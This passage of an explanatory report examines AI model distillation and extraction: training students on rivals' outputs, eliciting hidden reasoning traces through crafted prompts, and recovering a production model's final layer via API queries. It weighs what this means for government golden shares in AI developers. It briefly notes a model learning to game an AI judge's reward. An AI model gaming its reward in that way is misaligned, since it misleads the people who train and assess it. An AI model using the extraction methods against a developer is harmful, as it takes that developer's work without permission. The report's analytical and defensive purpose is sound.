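# Copying an AI model through its outputs, and what it means for government vetoes over AI developers

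## Background: models, outputs and special shares

Distillation is a method of training one artificial intelligence (AI) model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A company can use it to make a small, cheap version of its own large model, or to copy some of the abilities of a rival's model. A special share, or golden share, is a share in a company, usually held by a government, that carries few economic rights but lets its holder block certain decisions, such as a sale to a foreign buyer. The British government began keeping such shares in the 1980s in companies it was selling to private investors. Politicians and executives in the United States now discuss public stakes in AI developers, which could take the form of special shares. Distillation complicates this idea because another company can gain abilities from a developer's model without acquiring the model or any shares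 in the developer.

### What a model is

An AI model that answers questions or writes code consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. The first layer receives the text, each later layer transforms the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces the result.

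Training, not a programmer, sets the weights. The model makes an attempt, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After an enormous number of these corrections, the network can do things that nobody wrote instructions for.

Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further for new purposes. Almost all of the expense is in finding the numbers in that file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of AI science by an international group of experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, so developers who want to keep a model to themselves guard the file closely.

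### How developers train a model

Training comes in stages, and the difference between them matters a good deal for copying.

Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage. The developer gathers and cleans a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, and trains the model to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigned probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average error. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world but is not yet much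 use as an assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as many web pages do.

The later stages, which developers call post-training, turn the base model into something people will pay for. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of good behaviour, typically a request paired with a good answer, and trains the model to predict the answer. The arithmetic can be the same as in pre-training, but the developer now chooses the text carefully. People or software may produce the examples. When another model generates them, the procedure is called distillation.

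In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task, the attempts are graded, and an algorithm makes the better ones more likely in future. People can do the grading by judging which answers they prefer, or an automatic check can do it, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code to see whether it works. The developer needs only a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, not example answers for the model to imitate. Developers usually alternate between training techniques like this and testing until the model performs as they want.

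Post-training uses less computing power than pre-training but far more human labour, although AI-generated examples have begun to reduce that labour. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that earlier improvements came mainly from larger models and more data, but that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used. A few developers describe their post-training methods in detail, but little information is public about the methods used for most of the leading models.

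The extra computation at the time of use goes largely into reasoning. A reasoning model writes out its steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and defended that answer. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. The trace contains much more than the answer does, including the rejected ideas and the reasons for rejecting them. Developers often hide the trace from customers or show only a summary.

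### What a customer buys

Outputs are whatever a model returns to a user, such as an essay, a translation, a program or a diagnosis of why a program fails. Most people get them through a product such as ChatGPT, which combines OpenAI's models with a chat window, content filters and web search. Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), a paid channel through which software sends requests to the model.

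In an API call, the customer's program sends text over the internet to servers that the developer owns or rents. The servers run the text through the model's weights and send back the result, and the developer charges according to how much text went in and came out. A shop can run its customer-service chatbot this way on a model that it could never have built. The customer can store the answers like any other text, while the weights stay on the server.

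Developers call a model sold this way closed-weight. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its reasoning model R1 as an open-weight model, and several other Chinese companies also release strong open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model may still withhold the training data and much of the code, but the weights alone are enough to run the model and fine-tune it extensively.

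Nobody needs to copy an open-weight model through its outputs to possess it, so the worry about unauthorised copying mainly concerns closed-weight models. An open-weight model can, however, serve as the student when a closed model is copied. A company that wants to imitate a closed model can skip pre-training by downloading a capable open-weight model and starting from that.

### What a special share does

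Ordinary shares give their owner a part of the profits and a vote, both in proportion to the number held. A special share lets its holder veto certain actions, called trigger events, whatever the other shareholders want. The company's articles of association, the document that sets out how it governs itself, list these events. They typically include the purchase of more than a set percentage of the stock by one investor, the sale of a major asset or subsidiary, and the sale of the whole company. The directors and ordinary shareholders decide all other matters as they would in any other company.

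This kind of control appeals to governments because it costs them very little. To outvote everyone else with ordinary shares, a government would have to own, and pay for, more than half of them. With a special share, it can sell all the rest, keep the proceeds, leave daily business to private managers and still prevent the outcome it fears, usually a company important to national security being taken over by an owner it doesn't trust.

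The best-known recent case is the U.S. government's golden share in the steelmaker U.S. Steel. The Biden administration had blocked the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan on national security grounds. In June 2025 the Trump administration allowed the sale on condition that the government received a golden share, which Built In's *Trump Is Using Your Taxes to Boost Chipmaking and Rare Earths* describes as a non-financial stake. The share gives the government powers well beyond takeovers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation that opposes such deals, says in *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* that the share gives the president extensive control over the company's operations, and that the government used it within the year to block one of the company's decisions.

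China has a variant called special management shares. The NZ Herald reported that in 2016 China's media regulator advised state bodies taking these shares to ask for at least 1% of the company, a board seat and the right to review content. A director can influence a company throughout the year, whereas a veto can be used only when a trigger event occurs. This report is mostly about vetoes, in particular ownership-based vetoes, which are rights to block that apply only when shares, control, assets or rights in assets change hands.

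### Government stakes in AI developers

As of early December 2026, no government is publicly reported to hold a special share, with a veto over a sale, in any frontier AI developer (a company whose models are among the most capable in the world). There are proposals for such shares, some ordinary government investments, and two Chinese cases that come close.

The proposals are mostly American, and they concern money more than vetoes. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes public ownership of AI companies as something Washington wants but has not yet arranged. One plan it covers is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would claim 50% of every "systemically important" company in the industry, from chipmakers to AI developers, and pay the returns to the public each year. OpenAI proposed its own "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026, according to the American Action Forum, a Washington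 policy institute. By July, OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of its stock, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Its competitor Anthropic had not held such talks with the White House by then, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). A 5% holding of ordinary stock would give the government only 5% of the votes, so it would need special terms to block a sale.

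The American picture may be incomplete because the government publishes no consolidated list of what it owns. Fortune (2026) found no such list and counted 30 equity or near-equity deals worth about $26.7 billion, including 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. A special term in an agreement with an AI company could therefore go unnoticed for a while, but probably not for long, given how closely such companies are scrutinized.

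DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, raised nearly $16 billion in October 2026. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. It is not publicly known whether any of them obtained a veto.

The two closest cases are ByteDance and Alibaba, Chinese technology groups that build large AI models alongside their older businesses. Yang and Goh (2021) found that a company owned by three state entities had taken 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and a seat on its board. That subsidiary holds licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for a news service. In January 2023 a fund belonging to China's internet regulator took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. The NZ Herald's sources said the purpose was to tighten control over content on a video site and a web browser. Both groups therefore contain a golden share, but the shares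 are in media subsidiaries, and the rights attached to such deals are often unclear. Sayari (2026), a company that sells corporate ownership data, notes that the Chinese government has so far used golden shares mainly for media and content, and could extend them to other industries. No public information links either share to a veto over the sale of an AI model.

### The puzzle

A government special share over a frontier model is thus still hypothetical. Suppose a government holds such a share in a developer whose best model runs only on the developer's own servers. Nobody may buy the company, a large block of its stock, or the rights to the model without the responsible minister's consent. If a foreign competitor makes an offer and the minister refuses, the veto has worked as its drafters intended.

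The competitor's engineers then open several hundred accounts under unremarkable names and pay the usual price. Over a few weeks they send the model many problems in mathematics, programming and law and save every answer, although the developer's terms of service forbid customers to train rival models on them. They download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on the saved answers, after which it solves many problems it could not solve before. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek did something similar with OpenAI's models. In the hypothetical case, the developer's shareholders have not changed since the spring, the model's weights are still on the developer's servers, and nobody has needed to ask the minister for approval.

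If a rival can gain part of a model's ability by paying for its answers, what can a government still protect with a veto over who owns the developer?

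## How a model is trained on another model's outputs

The engineers in the hypothetical case saved a model's answers and trained another model on them. This is one of several forms of distillation. In the oldest form, the student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to every possible answer. A company copying a competitor's model usually has only the teacher's text to work from, but it can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers or write exercises for it.

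### Matching probabilities

Researchers developed the technique to make models smaller. Training many models and averaging their answers reliably improves predictions, but such an ensemble is slow and takes up a lot of memory. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed large ensembles into smaller, faster models, usually without much loss of performance, so that they could run on devices as weak as a hearing aid. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed the idea further at Google in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and called their version distillation. They argued that people tend to equate a model's knowledge with its particular weights, which makes it hard to see how a different model could have the same knowledge. They preferred to think of that knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. A second network with different weights and a different size can learn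 the same mapping from examples of the first network's inputs and outputs.

The last layer of a network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of answer *i*, *q*ᵢ is its probability, and the sum is over all possible answers. *T* is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal.

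Suppose an image classifier looks at a photograph of a BMW and gives "car" a score of 4, "garbage truck" 2 and "carrot" 0. At *T* = 1 the exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At *T* = 4 the scores are first divided by 4, which gives 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order is the same, but the probabilities of the two wrong answers are now large enough to affect a student's training.

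The probabilities of those wrong answers are useful because they show that a BMW is much more like a garbage truck than like a carrot, which a person's label of "car" would not. Hinton and colleagues, who used this comparison, call the teacher's probabilities soft targets. A teacher that classifies handwritten digits might give one 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. These probabilities show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but they are so close to zero that they would barely influence the student at *T* = 1. Raising the temperature increases their influence.

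To train the student, engineers run both models on the same inputs at the same high temperature. If *p*ᵢ is the teacher's probability for answer *i* and *q*ᵢ the student's, the student's error is the cross-entropy, −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ. This is as small as it can be when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Where the correct answer *c* is known, the engineers can add the ordinary training error, −log *q*_c, calculated at a temperature of 1. The full loss is then

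*L* = (1 − λ) · *T*² · (−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ) + λ · (−log *q*_c)

where λ sets the balance between imitating the teacher and getting the answer right. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the correct answers than on the soft targets. The factor *T*² is there because the corrections from soft targets shrink as the temperature rises. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1 like any other model.

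Soft targets change training from the first correction. If a student starts by giving all three answers a probability of one third, ordinary training on the label "car" lowers the scores for "garbage truck" and "carrot" equally. With soft targets at *T* = 4, each score changes in proportion to the gap between the student's probability and the teacher's. That gap is about 0.03 for the garbage truck and 0.15 for the carrot, so the carrot's score falls more than five times as fast.

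A student can learn about things missing from its own training examples. Hinton and colleagues trained a student to recognise handwritten digits using images that included no 3s. The student still recognised about 87% of the 3s in the test. Most of its errors arose because its bias for the answer "3", a single number in the model, was much too low. Once the researchers corrected that number, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

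The same calculation works for a language model, with tokens as the possible answers. At each position in a text, the teacher produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the student learns to match the whole list.

### Training on text alone

A developer distilling its own model can read all of these probabilities, but someone who pays for access to a rival's model generally gets only the finished answer. The rival's server produces it by picking one token according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models can also return scores for the 20 most likely tokens, but a vocabulary may contain 100,000. Matching probabilities also requires both models to have the same vocabulary, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out. If one model treats "distillation"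 as a single token and another splits it in two, their lists of probabilities cover different tokens.

A method that needs only text came from machine translation. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted a translation model small enough to run on a phone. They trained a large teacher, had it translate all the sentences in their training set, and then trained a small student on those translations as if people had written them. For an input *x* and a teacher's answer *y*, the student's error is −log *q*(*y* | *x*), where *q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the student gives to the whole answer. Since that probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, the error is the sum of the errors on each token, as in supervised fine-tuning.

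It may seem surprising that this works when the student never receives the probabilities. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probability *p*(*y* | *x*) for every answer that could possibly be written, by minimising

−Σ_y *p*(*y* | *x*) log *q*(*y* | *x*)

This sum covers too many possible answers to calculate, but it is the average of −log *q*(*y* | *x*) over answers drawn from the teacher, so it can be estimated from a sample of them. If the classifier above were queried about the BMW 100 times, with each answer drawn at random from its probabilities at *T* = 1, about 87 answers would be "car" and about 12 would be "garbage truck". A student trained on those 100 answers would receive roughly the information in the probabilities, but collecting them takes many more queries. A company copying a language model would rarely ask the same question so often, but similar choices of words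 and methods recur in the answers to thousands of different questions.

Instead of sampling, Kim and Rush kept one translation per sentence, the one that scored highest in a search through likely candidates. Training on these translations worked better than matching the teacher's probabilities word by word for English to German, and about equally well for Thai to English. At least for translation, the student lost little by not having the probabilities, even though the likeliest translation that a simple search could find accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's probability, on average, for German and English.

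The method has hardly changed since. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, describe it as the standard way to distil a closed model such as GPT-5 or Claude. Engineers collect prompts, save the teacher's responses and fine-tune a student on them, counting its errors on the responses but not on the prompts. Stanford University's Alpaca was one of the first models to show that this was feasible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

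A weakness of this method is that the student trains only on text that the teacher wrote. In use, it must continue from its own text, mistakes included, and the teacher's answers may never have shown it how to recover from such mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) reports that if the student errs at a small rate ε when following the teacher's steps, its total error over *n* steps can, in the worst case, grow in proportion to ε*n*². Roughly, there are *n* chances to go wrong, and each mistake can spoil up to *n* later steps. Doubling the length of a task can therefore quadruple the total error, which matters for long proofs and for software that works through many steps unattended.

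Chen and colleagues add that the student receives only examples of good answers and no information about its own typical faults. To address this, they save the student's own answer to every prompt before training. After a brief warm-up on the teacher's answers, they train the student to make the teacher's answers more likely and its own original answers less likely. This requires no further queries to the teacher. They assume that a small student's first attempts are almost always worse than a leading model's answers.

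A more thorough solution is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher gives feedback on the result. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) recommends it because the feedback is dense, meaning that the teacher can score every token instead of giving the whole answer a single score. This requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, which a closed model's API doesn't normally provide. A company with text-only access can still ask the teacher to judge the student's attempts.

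### Reasoning traces, marks and exercises

The simplest way to get more out of a teacher model is to collect its reasoning as well as its answers. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which gives the student almost nothing to imitate, while a reasoning trace may run to thousands of tokens, and the student gets a correction on each of them. Traces from a reasoning model also include steps where the model reflects on and checks its work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, observes that human-written solutions often omit these steps.

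DeepSeek used R1 as a teacher in this way, fine-tuning several smaller models on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). The students were Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, both open-weight models. But small models have struggled to learn from complex traces produced by much stronger teachers in several studies cited by *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026).

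When a developer hides the trace, a customer can ask the model to write a new one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked its model Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer, but a student could still learn useful steps from it.

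A teacher model can also grade the student's answers, so that the student learns from its own attempts. When DeepSeek trained R1, it used another of its own models, DeepSeek-V3, as a judge. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company gave V3 a question with two candidate answers and asked which was better. It repeated each comparison four times and randomised the order of the answers, in case V3 favoured whichever came first. It then averaged the verdicts and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek used the resulting 66,000 pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score for helpfulness.

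In the reinforcement learning that followed, R1 wrote 16 answers to each question. The training algorithm compared each answer's reward *r*ᵢ with the rest of its group by calculating an advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

If four answers score 8, 6, 6 and 4, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 1.41, so the advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The algorithm makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, and doesn't push the middle two in either direction. With longer use, the model could learn to score well with this kind of judge without giving better answers, so DeepSeek used the rewards based on V3's preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

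A company can just as easily use a rival's model as the judge. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Song and Zheng describe another method, which derives a separate rubric for each prompt by comparing the teacher's answers with the student's, then rewards the student for meeting the criteria. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) stresses that such feedback applies to what the student currently writes rather than to a fixed set of examples collected earlier. When the teacher only grades, the student trains on text it wrote itself.

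A teacher model can also write problems for reinforcement learning, which needs many of them, preferably ones that software can mark. For R1, DeepSeek assembled about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The mathematics problems came with reference answers and the programming problems with tests. Writing such material by hand is slow, but a strong model can produce it in bulk. Anthropic says the companies it accuses wanted either good responses to train on directly or tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning.

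A student trained on the teacher's exercises may never see any of the teacher's solutions. It doesn't imitate the teacher as Hinton's students did, but the exercises are still the teacher's outputs, and the company benefits from a competitor's work when it builds its own training course. The student may also surpass the teacher, since a test can confirm that a program works even if the teacher could not have written it.

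### Distillation that developers permit

All of these procedures are routine inside AI companies. Anthropic says that leading developers regularly distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, adds in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that developers may authorise distillation to adapt a model to a specialised field such as the life sciences. American security agencies accuse Chinese companies of distilling on an industrial scale, but still call distillation "a legitimate and useful technique" in an advisory reported in *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026).

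Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher model's developer has not agreed to it. The loss function is the same either way, but the developer has better training material. It can use its model's probabilities and full reasoning traces, while an outsider usually has only the text the model returns.

### Other ways of copying a model

Distillation is technically different from stealing a model's file, whether or not the law treats it as theft. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that discussions of distillation often assume it is a form of theft. Distillation also differs from the other ways one developer's work ends up in another's model. These methods can be distinguished by whether they copy the model's parameters (also called weights), its behaviour, or the ideas behind it.

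Someone who steals a model's weights has an identical copy and can see the full probabilities it computes. Distillation instead trains a second model, the student, to imitate the behaviour of the first, the teacher. The student has its own weights, often has a different size and design, and resembles the teacher only as far as training made it. The company doing the distillation must also supply a student capable enough to learn and the computing power to train it.

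Between these two lies parameter recovery, in which someone works out a model's weights from its answers. For very simple models this is easy. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied services that let customers query small predictive models over the internet. One common type, logistic regression, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)). Rearranging gives

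ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*

The customer chooses *x* and the service returns *p*, so every query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model that predicts loan defaults from income and age has two weights and a constant, and three well-chosen queries are enough to find all three. The researchers tried this on Amazon's service, using models they had trained in their own accounts to stand in for a victim's. They recovered a model that recognised digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Copying decision trees, another kind of model, took between about 1,150 and 4,000 queries on a service called BigML. All these copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

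Nobody has a comparable method for a whole large language model, where billions of weights interact through many layers, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). This layer multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a matrix of weights to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because *h* is much smaller than the vocabulary, the lists of scores can vary in only *h* independent ways. The researchers collected scores for more than *h* different prompts, until each new list was a combination of earlier ones. The number of lists it took to reach that point gave them *h*, and the collected scores gave them the final matrix, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

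The researchers had to obtain the scores indirectly because OpenAI's API reported probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. But the API also let customers raise the score of any token, so the researchers could work through the vocabulary by pushing a few tokens at a time into the top five. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the final layers of two small, older models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12. They also found the value of *h* for two versions of the much more widely used GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the final layers of those versions would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so.

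These sums are tiny, but they buy only a tiny share of the model. Carlini and colleagues also tested the method on Meta's LLaMA 65B, whose internal list has 8,192 numbers and whose vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Its final layer contains about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the model's 65 billion. They saw no obvious way to get past that layer, and OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. More recent work is still small in scale. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered the output layer of a small model without seeing any probabilities. Such attacks copy real parameters, but far too few to run the model, so a company that wants a rival's abilities has much more to gain from distillation.

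A developer can also learn from a rival by reading its papers. It then copies ideas, and has to supply its own data, computing power and model. The resulting model need not be trained on any of the rival model's outputs. DeepSeek's account of R1 includes the formula for the advantage given above, the rewards and many of the training settings, and other developers have used the approach heavily. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes the view that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have been inspired by R1 in some way.

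Accidental contamination is the hardest case to distinguish from deliberate distillation. People post chatbots' answers on web pages, and developers collect web pages for pre-training. The new model then learns to predict text that another model wrote, and may pick up some of that model's behaviour. DeepSeek says this happened to the base model behind R1. In a statement reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company says it pre-trained the model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It denies intentionally adding such text in the final phase of pre-training.

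In both deliberate distillation and contamination, the student learns to predict the teacher's tokens. Someone distilling on purpose can choose queries that target skills the student lacks. With contamination, the developer sends no queries, and the copied answers are scattered through much more text from other sources. Either way, the student may end up with some of the teacher's phrases and habits, so a resemblance to another company's model is weak evidence, by itself, that anyone set out to copy it. Records of who sent which queries are much better evidence, and the teacher's developer usually has them.

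## How much capability passes to the copy

A competitor would have little reason to buy a model's developer if it could copy all of the model's capabilities from its outputs, but copying only the writing style would give it nothing that a government needs to protect. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much a "student" model gains from training on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The gains increased sharply once those outputs included the teacher's written reasoning.

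A student's score after training is hard to interpret alone, because the student could already do something beforehand. A more useful figure is the share of the gap between student and teacher that the training closed:

share closed = (after − before) / (teacher − before)

If a student model rises from 20% to 50% on a test where its teacher scores 80%, it has closed half the initial gap between them. Many published experiments leave out one of these three scores.

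### Imitations of ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained student models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's outputs. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the student models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

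Tests with right and wrong answers gave very different results. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, a student with 13 billion weights answered 20% correctly before training on ChatGPT's answers and 15% afterwards. ChatGPT answered 31% correctly. The student had learned to write fluent, confident, well-organised answers, and the crowd workers had not noticed how many of them were wrong. Adding more of ChatGPT's answers barely helped, but starting from a larger base model helped a lot.

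Style probably passes to a student more easily than knowledge because every answer is an example of the style, while any particular fact appears in very few answers. Gudibande and colleagues did copy some knowledge by training the same student on a smaller set of questions and answers resembling the test. Its score rose from 20% to 27%, which closed nearly two thirds of the gap. A broad copy of ChatGPT would have needed an enormous amount of such data, so they advised open-source developers to concentrate on building better base models. But a company that wants only one skill can focus its queries on that skill. CNAS, a Washington research institute, makes the same point about distillation today (CNAS, 2026).

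### Students of reasoning models

The student models of 2023 were trained mostly on finished answers. DeepSeek trained its students on the reasoning as well, by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. *DeepSeek-R1* compares one of these students with a model that had no teacher. Both started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek fine-tuned the student on the samples without reinforcement learning, and trained the other model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems.

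The test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. On a single attempt, the distilled model solved 72.6%, the model trained by reinforcement learning alone solved 47.0%, and R1, the teacher, solved 79.8%. The distilled model also outscored the reinforcement-learning model on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science (62.1% to 55.0%), and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (57.2% to 40.2%). DeepSeek concluded that a small model learns more from a strong teacher than from its own large-scale reinforcement learning, which also takes far more computing power. It added that exceeding current limits of ability may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

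DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could use as many full reasoning traces as it liked. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) had to rely on another company's API for *s1: Simple test-time scaling*. They collected reasoning traces and answers from a Google Gemini model for about 59,000 questions, then selected only 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips.

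Training raised the student's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score reached 56.7% when the researchers made the student reason for longer by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The teacher scored 60.0%, so training alone closed about 70% of the gap, and training with longer reasoning closed 90%. These figures are rough because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, but an increase from 8 correct answers to 17 is unlikely to be luck.

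Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their base model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in pre-training, and that the 1,000 worked solutions, too few to teach competition mathematics on their own, taught it to use what it had learned. This would also explain why the imitations of ChatGPT failed. Their base models were much weaker, and the short answers they were trained on contained little of the working that might have brought out any ability they had.

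Google's API no longer returns such traces. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, writes in his newsletter Interconnects that the likely reason is fear of distillation. Leading developers now typically show only a summary, so someone copying a closed model needs to know how much less a student model learns from a summary than from the full trace.

### Full traces and summaries

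Anthropic and OpenAI each tested this in 2026. Anthropic's teacher was Claude Opus 4.8. The journalist 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a student trained on the teacher's full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. The benchmark has 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves each one by changing the code so that the project's tests pass. The difference of 8.6 points is 43 problems.

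The teacher scored 88.6%, according to Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8*, which takes the figure from Anthropic's documentation. Both students came fairly close to that, but 许 doesn't give the student's score before training, so we can't tell how much of the gap the training closed. If the student started at 40%, the full traces closed 83% of the gap and the summaries 65%, so a summary gives away most of what the trace does. If it started at 70%, which is plausible for a strong open-weight model in 2026, the full traces closed 56% and the summaries only 10%, so a summary gives away very little.

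OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A high score may therefore partly reflect memorised solutions. If the teacher had memorised some, its traces could have passed them on. These faults affect the comparison between the two students less than they affect each score, because both students took the same test. But a score of 80.4% is not good evidence that the student could do four fifths of such work in a new project.

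OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) includes an experiment on computer security, and a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), gives the details. The teacher, a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the summaries that users can see and another copy on the full traces. It then trained both briefly with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and gave them two security tests. One of these, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as web browser components.

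With the largest allowance for reasoning, about 520,000 tokens, the scores were:

| Test | Stage | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

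Training on full traces worked clearly better than training on summaries in all four comparisons. But the result on ExploitBench reversed when the students were limited to about 16,000 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%, probably because the latter had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens before it finished.

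日本時事新聞 doesn't report a score for the untrained student either. But the student trained on summaries scored 1.5% on SEC-bench Pro before reinforcement learning, so the summaries alone cannot have added more than 1.5 points on that test. Its developer then raised the score by 29.1 points with a small amount of reinforcement learning, although the summaries may have prepared the student to benefit from that training.

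The teacher in this experiment did ordinary programming and defensive security work, while ExploitBench measures skill at attack. OpenAI concluded that a large enough collection of full traces teaches skills that apply well beyond the original tasks, even when every task was permitted. This is reasonable, since finding a weakness to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it. OpenAI has an interest in the result, because it supports the company's decision to hide traces that customers pay for. The company says it will repeat the experiment with other students and training procedures.

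A third experiment, *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), does report gains over the untrained student. Its teacher was a closed model that returned only text. Two small students could consult the teacher during long tasks while they trained, then took the tests without help. The smaller student, with 4 billion weights, gained 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 5.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a programming test. The larger, with 9 billion, gained 9.9 and 4.4 points. It reached 30.3%, close to the 30.6% scored by a model of the same generation with 35 billion weights. These gains are useful but much smaller than those on competition mathematics, perhaps because long tasks give a small model more chances to go wrong.

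### Reinforcement learning after distillation

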